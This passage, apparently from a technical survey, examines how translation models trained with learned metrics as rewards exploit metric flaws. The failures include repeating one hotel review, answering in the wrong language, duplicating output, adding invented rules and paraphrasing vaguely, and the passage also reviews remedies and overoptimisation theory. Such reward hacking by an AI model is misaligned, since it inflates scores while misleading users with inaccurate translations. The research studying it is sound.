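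The extent of this problem depends on how hard the system searches for high scores. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) compared using a metric to select training data, to reward the model, and to choose among finished translations (reranking). For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has the same clipping as GRPO but estimates advantages with a critic. The table shows their English–German results with COMET-QE in each role.

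| Use of COMET-QE | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training on 4.5 million pairs) | 35.04 | 84.40 | 39.50 |
| Filter (likelihood training on the best 500,000) | 35.45 | 85.50 | 42.00 |
| Filter and reward | 35.96 | 86.70 | 44.70 |
| Filter and reranking | 31.46 | 87.10 | 53.80 |
| Filter, reward and reranking | 32.73 | 87.30 | 53.20 |

Filtering the data raised the COMET score almost as much as the reinforcement learning that followed. The choice of reward hardly mattered. Training with BLEU as the reward gave a COMET score of 86.80, slightly higher than training with COMET-QE. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a better metric makes a better reward, although Ramos and colleagues conclude that neural metrics make better rewards than BLEU.

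Reranking had a much stronger effect than training. Picking the best of 100 candidates raised COMET-QE by nearly 12 points, compared with fewer than three from training on it, while BLEU fell by four. In English–French, BLEURT also fell, from 68.1 to 66.2, while COMET-QE rose from 13.5 to 39.1, so freer wording may not be the only reason for the lower BLEU. Ramos and colleagues suspect overfitting to the metric. Their training may have avoided this because it used beam search instead of random sampling, and so included few unusual translations that the metric might overrate. A longer or broader search could remove that protection, and Attia and Fikri's Aymara translations collapsed when they trained on BLEURT.

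### Rewards for individual words

Some newer metrics mark errors as well as giving a score. XCOMET, for example, predicts which words of a translation are wrong and whether each error is minor, major or critical. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) turns these marks into a reward for each token, instead of using one score for every word. If XCOMET marks "50" in the leaflet sentence, training can penalise that token without penalising "not with alcohol". This depends on the metric detecting the error.

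It also requires a number for each severity. The researchers' scale gives 8 to a correct token, 4 to a minor error, 2 to a major one and 1 to a critical one. They compared it with several others, including an MQM scale of 0, −1, −5 and −25. Training maximises the sum of the rewards over the translation, so the choice of scale can change which translation scores highest. The next table shows the sums for four versions of the leaflet sentence, ignoring a slight discount for later tokens. The sums assume XCOMET marks "50" and the invented advice "with water" as major errors.

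| Translation | Scale 8, 4, 2, 1 | Scale 0, −1, −5, −25 | Scale −1, −2, −4, −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 64 | 0 | −8 |
| B (50 mg) | 58 | −5 | −11 |
| C (no warning about alcohol) | 32 | 0 | −4 |
| "Take 15 mg daily with water, not with alcohol" | 68 | −10 | −16 |

All three scales penalise the wrong dose. But an omission leaves no words in the translation to mark, so C loses nothing on the MQM scale. On the third scale C scores best, because every extra word lowers the score. On the researchers' scale every word raises the score, even a wrong one, so the addition scores higher than the correct translation although the metric has marked it as an error. Ramos and colleagues note that clipping limits this advantage for longer translations.

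In English–French translation of TED talks, only Ramos and colleagues' own scale clearly improved on likelihood training, raising COMET-22 from 86.01 to 87.17. The MQM scale gave 85.97, the third scale 85.90, and a reversed MQM scale of 25, 5, 1 and 0 only 82.20. Ramos and colleagues credit the gradual steps between severities, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the third scale also doubles at each step and gained nothing. The sign of the rewards may matter as much. Their scale also lowered chrF from 67.59 to 60.07 while raising BLEU by almost a point, which is puzzling because both metrics measure overlap with the same reference.

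The gains on automatic scores extended to other models. On the WMT 2024 English–German test, the translation model Tower reached a COMET-22 score of 72.18 with likelihood training, 72.73 with sentence-level XCOMET rewards and 74.66 with token-level XCOMET rewards. These rewards are slow to compute, since XCOMET processed about 760 tokens a second, compared with about 224,000 for BLEU.

Ramos and colleagues also asked two professional translators to rate 200 segments from the WMT 2018 English–German test set from 0 to 100. The table shows their average ratings alongside the automatic scores for the whole test set. All three systems are versions of NLLB-200.

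| Training | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi-23 | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 87.18 | 72.57 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level reward | 87.18 | 72.84 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token-level reward | 88.27 | 75.16 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

The human ratings improved with one reward and the learned metrics with the other. The sentence-level reward left COMET-22 unchanged, but both translators rated the resulting translations two to three points higher than those from likelihood training. The token-level reward then raised COMET-22 by over a point and COMETKiwi-23 by more than two, but the human ratings did not improve on average.

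In a second comparison, on Tower's translations of the newer test, the token-level version averaged 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence-level version. The advantage was larger for long texts, where a single score gives the least information about which words are wrong. The translators gave overall ratings but did not mark types of error, so the results don't establish whether token-level rewards reduced wrong numbers, names or negations.

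## How reward can rise while translations get worse

A metric that misses some translation errors can still be a useful reward. Whether training on it improves translations depends on how large its scoring errors are, which translations they affect, and how strongly training selects for high scores.

### Selecting for quality and for error

Suppose the reward of a translation is its true quality plus an error made by the metric, and that the two are independent. Let both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the model's samples. If the system samples 8 translations and keeps the one with the highest reward, that reward averages about 2.01. On average, half of it is quality and half is error, because a high total is as likely to come from one as from the other. The reward therefore rises twice as much as the quality, but the chosen translation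 is still about one standard deviation better than a typical sample.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version. On this scale, the average quality of translations with reward u is

u × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, quality would make up only a fifth of the reward, and choosing the best of 8 would improve quality by 0.64 instead of 1.01. The gain shrinks as the metric gets worse, but it never becomes a loss, however many samples the system draws.

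A more pessimistic view is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) applies it to text generation, where a system can end up getting high scores from a model that imitates people's opinions without satisfying those people. Quality can fall in this way only if at least one of the assumptions above is wrong.

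The assumption of normal errors rules out rare but very large ones. Suppose instead that one sample in 1,000 is a bad translation that the metric overrates, with a quality of −3 and an error of +10. Its reward of 7 is higher than that of practically every ordinary sample. The table shows what happens when the system keeps the sample with the highest reward.

| Samples per sentence | Chance that an overrated one wins | Average reward | Average quality |
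|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 2.05 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.88 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.11 | −1.05 |

Repeated training has the same effect as drawing 1,000 samples per sentence, which few systems do. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the highest-scoring of its 8 samples exactly, then samples again. The share of overrated translations grows from 0.1% to 0.8% after one round, then to 6%, 40% and 98% over the next three. Four rounds of choosing the highest-scoring of 8 are equivalent to choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 original samples. Real training moves in smaller steps, but in a similar pattern, bad outputs stay rare for much of the run and then quickly become common, while the reward rises throughout.

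### How large the errors must be

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a penalty on KL divergence, the measure of drift also used in GRPO, keeps the model close to its starting point. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential function.

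With normally distributed errors in the reward, raising the average error by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50, which is a very large change to the model. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x², errors above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. If the model raises this to once in 100,000 outputs, the average reward goes up by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. The penalty barely increases, and the other 99,999 outputs are no better than before.

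Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn unlimited reward in this way while its quality stays at its starting level. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit, if quality itself has no upper limit. They also examined two reward models for general-purpose language models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random token sequences.

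This is only partly reassuring for translation. BLEURT scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be enormous, but an error only has to exceed the differences between ordinary translations to rank a bad one above them. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to fail in practice. For example, a metric that gives high scores to fluent sentences unrelated to the source makes its largest errors on the worst translations.

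### Where quality starts to fall

Measuring the turning point with human raters would require a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two texts the gold model scored higher, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. They used general written instructions as tasks and did not test translation separately.

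As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best of n samples: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. For the best of n samples, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Independent normal errors alone can't explain the fall, since they would make quality rise steadily.

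Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and so did more training comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run, and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model should drift for a given number of comparisons.

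Translation metrics are also trained on a limited set of human judgements, so the same rise and fall is plausible for them. Gao and colleagues' numbers are harder to apply to translation, because their gold and proxy models had the same basic design and may share weaknesses that human readers would notice.

### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested metrics by training translation models on them. They first trained Transformers by maximum likelihood to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They then continued with minimum risk training (MRT), using one metric at a time as the reward. If every other metric falls sharply during MRT, the rewarded metric probably has a serious flaw.

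The table shows the English–German changes at the point where the rewarded metric was highest. BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in the translation with those of the words in the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a text-generating network assigns to the translation. UniTE is a learned metric similar to COMET. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
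|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The model with the highest BLEURT score translated 689 of the 3,003 English test sentences into the same German text. The text praises a hotel's location and staff, and contains the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". The model translated another 386 sentences into a version that differs by one capital letter, so these two outputs account for over a third of the test set.

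BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference, but it still gave the hotel text high scores against unrelated references. The text scored 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, and they found others for BARTScore. A German–English model trained on BARTScore produced "Mallorca!" over and over, with one such string appearing 141 times.

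Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The English–German training data contains many hotel reviews, so likelihood training had already made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's own training data comes partly from the same sources and includes many synthetic examples, which may have taught it to score hotel reviews too highly. This fits the selection argument, since a flaw in the metric matters only if the model sometimes produces text that triggers it. Yan and colleagues did not retrain BLEURT on more balanced data, so the second cause remains a conjecture.

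They attribute BARTScore's failure to its design. A metric that uses a network's probabilities tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as repeated words. With another version of BARTScore, the model learned additions that it could attach to the end of a correct translation without lowering the score.

The candidates in these experiments came from beam search, which may have prevented a collapse in the experiment by Ramos and colleagues but evidently doesn't always prevent one. The language pair mattered more. Training on BLEURT also failed for English–Chinese, but for all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT.

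To repair the training, Yan and colleagues first mixed the reward with ordinary likelihood training:

loss = λ × MRT loss + (1 − λ) × likelihood loss

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. The likelihood term helps because it scores every token of the human translation, and a model that always writes about hotels gives those tokens very low probabilities.

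Their other repair was to combine two metrics in one reward, so that a text has to score well on both. Although BERTScore and BLEURT rely on the same kind of encoder, combining them prevented the collapse, probably because BERTScore compares individual words. Adding COMET to BLEURT raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. With BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human translations and practically the maximum for 3,003 outputs. The model had therefore stopped repeating itself, but varied outputs can still be inaccurate. The study had no human raters, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

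### Extra text and the wrong language

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, found similar failures with quality estimation (QE). Their method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), closely resembles the repeated selection described above. In each round, the model samples eight translations of each sentence and trains on the one a QE metric scores highest, as if it were a human translation. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, for 10 rounds and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 for 20.

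One Chinese source sentence introduces the rules for drinking Red Label whisky and ends with a colon. The metric, COMET-QE-DA, gave these scores to three translations:

| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct English | 2.84 |
| Correct English, followed by five invented rules | 5.60 |
| German instead of English | 4.58 |

The invented rules include never drinking alone and not drinking on an empty stomach. They are sensible and follow naturally after a colon, but none of them are in the source. If all three translations were among the eight samples, RAFT would train the model to add text.

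Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were rare early in training but could become much more common late in training, as expected from the selection argument. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT fell at some point while the reward rose in three of four settings, in one of them from the start. The high-resource pairs were English–Chinese and English–German, and the low-resource pairs were English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech. The next table gives average COMET and BLEURT scores on the test sets.

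| Model and languages | Before RAFT | RAFT | RAFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 81.0 / 67.6 | 82.8 / 69.7 | 83.1 / 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 74.3 / 58.6 | 82.6 / 69.6 | 82.6 / 69.5 |
| NLLB-200, high-resource | 76.5 / 61.2 | 77.8 / 61.7 | 78.2 / 63.1 |
| NLLB-200, low-resource | 71.2 / 59.4 | 73.6 / 41.4 | 79.3 / 65.9 |

In the last row, RAFT raised COMET by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. The contrast is sharpest for Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1 and chrF from 25.7 to 10.3. When He and colleagues read the low-resource outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language.

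COMET did not reveal this, although it uses a reference translation and was not the reward. It is closely related to COMET-QE-DA, and He and colleagues suspect that neither metric detects wrong-language output. BLEURT did reveal it, despite failing as a reward in Yan and colleagues' experiments, so a seriously flawed metric can still be a good check on training that does not optimise for it.

To stop the collapse, He and colleagues added two checks. A language identification program tests whether the translation is in the requested language, and a length check compares the token counts of the translation and the source. If either check fails, the penalty is infinite, so RAFT never selects that translation. As the table shows, the checks turned the 18-point loss in BLEURT into a gain of more than six points, and they barely lowered scores where RAFT already worked.

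He and colleagues set the limits of the length check to cover the most common half of the length ratios in the training data, so about half of the human translations in that data would fail it. This does little harm if at least one good candidate passes, but the check may discourage correct translations that are unusually short or long. In the leaflet example, it would probably reject C, which omits the warning about alcohol and has less than half as many words as the source. It would accept B, because changing 15 to 50 leaves the length unchanged.

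The checks did not always work. With UniTE as the reward, NLLB-200's average BLEURT score on the high-resource languages fell by 0.7 points even with the penalty, and He and colleagues suspect the cause is errors that neither check covers. They also tried minimum risk training instead of RAFT, with a QE reward. The reward again rose while quality fell, and adding the penalty did not make training stable.

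Because they doubted the metrics, He and colleagues asked professional translators to compare LLaMA-2's translations before and after RAFT with the penalty. The translators judged the new version better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. These figures include ties, possibly many, since BLEURT for English–Chinese rose by at most 0.7 points. The study is good evidence that the training did not make these translations worse, but it does not cover the low-resource languages, where the collapse was most severe, and the translators judged overall quality rather than accuracy.

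He and colleagues say their method doesn't address hallucinations because they are hard to detect. A hallucination can be in the right language and of normal length, like D in the leaflet example. Language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little data.

### Visible collapse and quiet loss of detail

A developer can easily notice hundreds of identical hotel reviews or an answer in German instead of English, but training can also make translations gradually less specific. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a possible case in *Translation with Thought*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 sentence pairs from fields such as law, medicine and fiction. When COMET or COMETKiwi was the only reward, it rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They conclude that the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, but they do not report how often either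 happened.

Feng and colleagues had seen the same pattern with a COMETKiwi reward and a model from the same family, and they interpreted it as faithful translation in freer wording. BLEU can fall either for that reason or because the translations are less accurate. With A as the reference, "Take the medicine daily, not with drinks" has a BLEU score of 0.37, although it omits the dose and no longer mentions alcohol clearly. The accurate paraphrase "Take 15 mg once a day and avoid alcohol" scores 0 because it shares no run of four tokens with A.

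This also limits Ye and colleagues' remedy, which was to add BLEU to COMET in the reward. BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi then all rose during training. Adding BLEU makes it harder to earn reward by copying the source or drifting far from the reference. But as the two leaflet translations show, it can also favour a vague sentence that keeps the reference's wording over an accurate one that doesn't.

Translations can become vaguer even when the metric makes no extreme errors. Suppose that leaving out an awkward detail lowers a translation's quality by 1 point, but the metric overrates the smoother sentence by 1.5 points, so the omission raises the reward by half a point. Each update then makes such omissions slightly more likely, though no single output looks absurd. Checks for collapse don't detect the problem because the sentences are all different, in the right language and of nearly normal length.

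Ye and colleagues' further tests don't settle whether the combined reward protects accuracy. They had a language model classify the errors in translations by their 14-billion-parameter system, which was also trained on written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Accuracy errors made up 55% of the total, compared with 50% to 53% for seven other models. These are shares of each model's own errors, so the higher figure may only reflect fewer style errors.

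Three professional translators also compared this system with others on 100 sentences translated between Chinese and English. They preferred it to TowerInstruct-13B, a specialised translation model, in 54% of comparisons and preferred TowerInstruct in 30%. Against the much larger DeepSeek-R1, it won 41% and lost 47%. That difference is small for 100 sentences, but Ye and colleagues' system had scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on automatic metrics. Its average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi, two of which had also been its reward, was 1.2 points higher on the fields it had trained on and 0.8 points higher on others.

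## Penalties, combined rewards and updated reward models

Adding BLEU to a COMET reward, as Ye and colleagues did, is one way to repair a faulty reward. Researchers have also rejected outputs with an obvious fault, rescaled rewards so that none dominates, penalised drift from the starting model, and retrained the reward model as the translator changed. These repairs prevent different failures, but none directly checks whether numbers or negations are translated correctly.

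### Rejecting the wrong language

He and colleagues excluded candidates that failed a language or length check. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, included a similar language check in a GRPO reward, but replaced the length limits with a score for how well the words in the source and translation correspond. Their method, WALAR, trains on untranslated text, so it suits languages with few human translations. The main part of the reward is a reference-free MetricX score, which runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

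Liu and colleagues first used MetricX alone as the reward. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX can also take a reference translation as input, and they think MetricX treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Larger models did not do this but failed in other ways. When the task was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase, and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety.

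The full reward has two cases:

wrong language: −25

right language: MetricX + 20 × F1

A language identification program called GlotLID decides which case applies. F1 measures word alignment. A multilingual network produces a vector for each word in context, and the method links a source word to an output word if their vectors are similar enough. With m source words, n output words and L links,

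F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Unlinked source words lower the score, which discourages omissions. Unlinked output words also lower it, which discourages additions, an error that Kong and colleagues' coverage ratio did not penalise. Another program masks passages in other languages before the method computes F1, so copied source words add nothing to the score.

The next table shows the effect on LLaMAX3-8B, a language model built for translation among about 100 languages. SpBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, so it works across many writing systems.

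| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – |

The language check alone solved the wrong-language problem, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value and the outputs were still too long. Adding the alignment score brought the average length close to that of the references. The short outputs from training on MetricX alone do not prove that the model omitted content, because almost all of them were in the wrong language and languages differ in how many tokens they need. An average length can also hide omissions in some sentences and additions in others.

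Liu and colleagues used GlotLID both in the reward and to count wrong-language outputs afterwards. If training taught the model to write wrong-language text that GlotLID mistakes for the target language, the 4.44% would not include it. The higher spBLEU is better evidence that wrong-language output became less common, since text in the wrong language shares few word pieces with the reference.

### Words that correspond but differ in meaning

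Word alignment tests whether each word has a counterpart, not whether the counterpart is correct. The table shows what the alignment part of the reward would be for each translation of the leaflet sentence, which has nine German tokens. This assumes the method links only words with the same role, including "50" with the German "15".

| Translation | Links | F1 | Reward from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
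| A (correct) | 8 | 16/17 | 18.8 |
| B (50 mg) | 8 | 16/17 | 18.8 |
| C (no warning about alcohol) | 4 | 8/13 | 12.3 |
| "Take 15 mg daily with alcohol" | 6 | 12/15 | 16.0 |
| "Take 15 mg daily with water, not with alcohol" | 9 | 18/19 | 18.9 |
| D (unrelated) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alignment score strongly penalises the long omission and the hallucination but does not penalise the wrong dose. Leaving out "not" and the comma lowers the score by 2.8 points, the same as leaving out any other two linked words. If the translation said "always with alcohol" and the method linked "always" to the German "nicht", the score would not penalise the reversed warning either.

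The translation with the addition scores slightly higher than the correct one, because both instances of "with" can link to the German "mit" and the formula counts links instead of covered words. A longer addition with no counterpart in the source would lower the score, and the average lengths suggest that the model did not exploit repeated words on a large scale. In all these cases, any further penalty must come from MetricX.

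### How much weight to give each score

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the alignment score. The table gives averages on a validation set. The MetricX and XCOMET scores are calculated using a reference, and any output in the wrong language gets the minimum score on both.

| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
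| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

As the weight increases from 0 to 20, spBLEU rises while MetricX gets worse. At a weight of 5, the model already has about 80% of the gain in spBLEU with half the loss in MetricX, and XCOMET is at its highest. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more. They argue that it is more reliable for languages with little data, and that training on a learned metric can inflate scores on such metrics.

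This is a reasonable argument, but spBLEU gives accurate paraphrases low scores, so the table cannot show which weight produces the most accurate translations. Finding out would require people to compare translations from models trained with different weights.

The reward was also useful without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and used it for ordinary likelihood training. This raised average spBLEU from 17.3 to 18.8, about 70% of the gain from GRPO, but produced only about a third of GRPO's gain in XCOMET.

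Native speakers compared the original LLaMAX model with the one trained on the full reward. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and judged 34% to be ties, which leaves 24% for the original. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. These are clear improvements in two difficult language pairs. However, the annotators judged overall quality, so the comparison does not show whether wrong numbers or reversed negations became rarer. Some of the wins may reflect fewer outputs in the wrong language.

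### Keeping one reward from dominating

A combined reward offers protection only if each part influences the update. GRPO adds the rewards and divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the part that varies most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that, for uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √26, about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence.

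MO-GRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them:

advantage = sum over all rewards of (reward − its group mean) / its standard deviation in the group

In the same example, both correlations become 1/√2, about 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to produce translations that were both accurate and easy to read. They used BLEURT to reward accuracy and a readability score to reward ease of reading. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO was asked for easy Japanese but answered in English, writing "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This output scored 0.99 for readability because English contains no difficult Japanese words.

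The same thing happened in English–Chinese translation. Ichihara and colleagues ran that experiment with and without a large penalty for text that a language detector did not identify as Chinese. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge, preferred the output to the starting model's.

| Training | Not Chinese | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred | Preferred, with penalty |
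|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 14.7% | – | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Rescaling alone prevented the collapse, even though the reward did not specify the target language. The penalty reduced wrong-language output more than rescaling did, and ordinary GRPO with the penalty came close to MO-GRPO in the judge's preferences. A penalty therefore works well for a failure that developers can anticipate and detect, while rescaling is more useful when they do not know in advance which flaw in the reward the model will exploit.

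In an English–Japanese test, increasing GRPO's group from two samples to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. With MO-GRPO, BLEURT rose slightly. Setting the scales in advance from older data also prevented reward hacking, so recalculating them for each group does not seem essential.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every reward equal influence is a poor choice if some are less reliable than others. Rescaling within a group can also magnify tiny differences in BLEURT scores between equally accurate translations. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blamed this kind of problem for the collapse of their Tibetan model.

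Rescaling also does not improve the accuracy score itself. In the Japanese example above, MO-GRPO produced real Japanese but translated "working from home" with a word that means "homework". Ichihara and colleagues did no human evaluation, so the frequency of such errors is unknown.

### Making one reward conditional on another

Developers can also rank rewards, so that a less important one counts only after the translation reaches a minimum quality. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (Ouyang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that translate while a person is still speaking. Such a system can reduce its delay by writing something early, even if it is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues therefore rewarded a short delay only for sentences with a MetricX score of at least −5, and treated any sentence below this as if it had a delay of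 ten seconds.

In one comparison, rescaling quality and delay separately gave a delay of 1.56 seconds and a COMET score of 0.798. Adding the condition reduced the delay to 1.38 seconds and raised COMET to 0.823. BLEU rose from 41.1 to 43.4, still below the 44.5 measured before reinforcement learning. A similar rule could reward fluency only when a translation passes an accuracy test, but this would prevent a wrong dose in the leaflet only if the test could detect one.

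A condition of this kind also depends on comparing the right pieces of text. The system translates long recordings, so a program must match the translation to the reference sentence by sentence. One such program forced a match for every sentence, and the model learned to write stock phrases. For "There is a technique element too", it wrote the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you", and MetricX gave this a nearly perfect −0.53. Ouyang and colleagues switched to a program that can leave sentences unmatched and gave every unmatched sentence the worst score. This removes the incentive to write unrelated text if the program leaves that text unmatched, but it does not detect errors within correctly matched sentences. In their case studies, the final method made omissions slightly more likely, although adequacy and fluency improved.

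### Staying close to the starting model

A penalty for drift is attractive as a general safeguard because it does not require a list of possible faults. However, it seems to provide little protection at the weights common in translation. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 throughout, including in the run trained on MetricX alone, which ended with 92% of outputs in the wrong language.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that training raises the share of wrong-language outputs for a sentence from 7.67% to 92.43%, but leaves the relative probabilities within each kind of output unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting model is then

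0.924 × log(0.924/0.077) + 0.076 × log(0.076/0.923) ≈ 2.1

Multiplying this by 0.01 gives a penalty of about 0.02, while advantages in GRPO are typically around 1. The penalty is even smaller for subtler errors. If the starting model wrote "50" instead of "15" in 30% of its samples, raising this to 60% would give a divergence of about 0.19 and a penalty of 0.002.

The penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, whether or not the translations improve. A much larger weight on it would therefore discourage a collapse more strongly, but would also discourage useful changes of the same size. This is a particular problem in languages that the starting model translates badly, because a good translator has to differ greatly from it.

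### Retraining the reward model

A reward model trained in advance learns from the mistakes the translator makes at that time. Reinforcement learning then changes the translator, which may start to make mistakes that were not in the reward model's training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *RIVAL* when translating Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model ranked the two correctly 99.5% of the time.

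The reward kept rising during GRPO, but when GPT-4o scored the translations, the gap between the trained model's output and GPT-4o's own first narrowed and then widened. The trained model had learned to add content that was not in the subtitles.

The RIVAL method repeats two steps. First, the current translator produces new translations, and the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's translations above them, with some output from earlier rounds mixed in. Second, GRPO trains the translator against the updated reward model. If the translator has begun to add sentences, those additions appear among the reward model's examples of bad translation in the next round.

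GPT-4o graded the subtitle translations from 1 to 4 for accuracy and completeness.

| Training | Accuracy | Completeness | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.52 | 3.40 | 64.03 |
| Likelihood training on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 3.74 | 65.89 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 2.69 | 3.40 | 65.22 |
| GRPO, after one update | 3.28 | 3.86 | 66.27 |
| GRPO, after two updates | 3.06 | 3.82 | 66.49 |

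The first update to the reward model brought a large improvement, enough to overtake likelihood training. After the second, accuracy fell by 0.22 while COMETKiwi rose slightly. Updating the reward model therefore does not guarantee steady progress, and anyone relying on COMETKiwi alone would have missed the decline.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the large number of possible translations, which a simple preference between two systems constrains too little. For their experiments on WMT data, they therefore gave the reward model a second output that predicts BLEU. Without this output, English–Chinese BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14 over three rounds while COMETKiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91. When they added it, both scores rose, to 39.39 and 72.60. But on English–German, which was not part of the training, BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 and COMETKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74, though likelihood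 training did more damage. Li and colleagues set the weight of the drift penalty to zero.

A serious caveat to the subtitle results is that GPT-4o supplied the model translations, the references for scoring and the scores. It gave its own translations an average of 4.00 out of 4. Three people rated some of the output and largely agreed with GPT-4o's scores, but Li and colleagues did not have people compare the trained systems independently.

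The reward model may also learn to recognise a translator's style instead of its errors. Suppose Qwen writes the wrong number in one sentence in 500. A reward model can identify almost every GPT-4o translation from its phrasing and never learn to compare numbers. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake as Qwen, the pair contains no information about the mistake. Retraining is most useful against new errors that are common in the translator's output but rare in the stronger system's.

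### Metrics kept out of training

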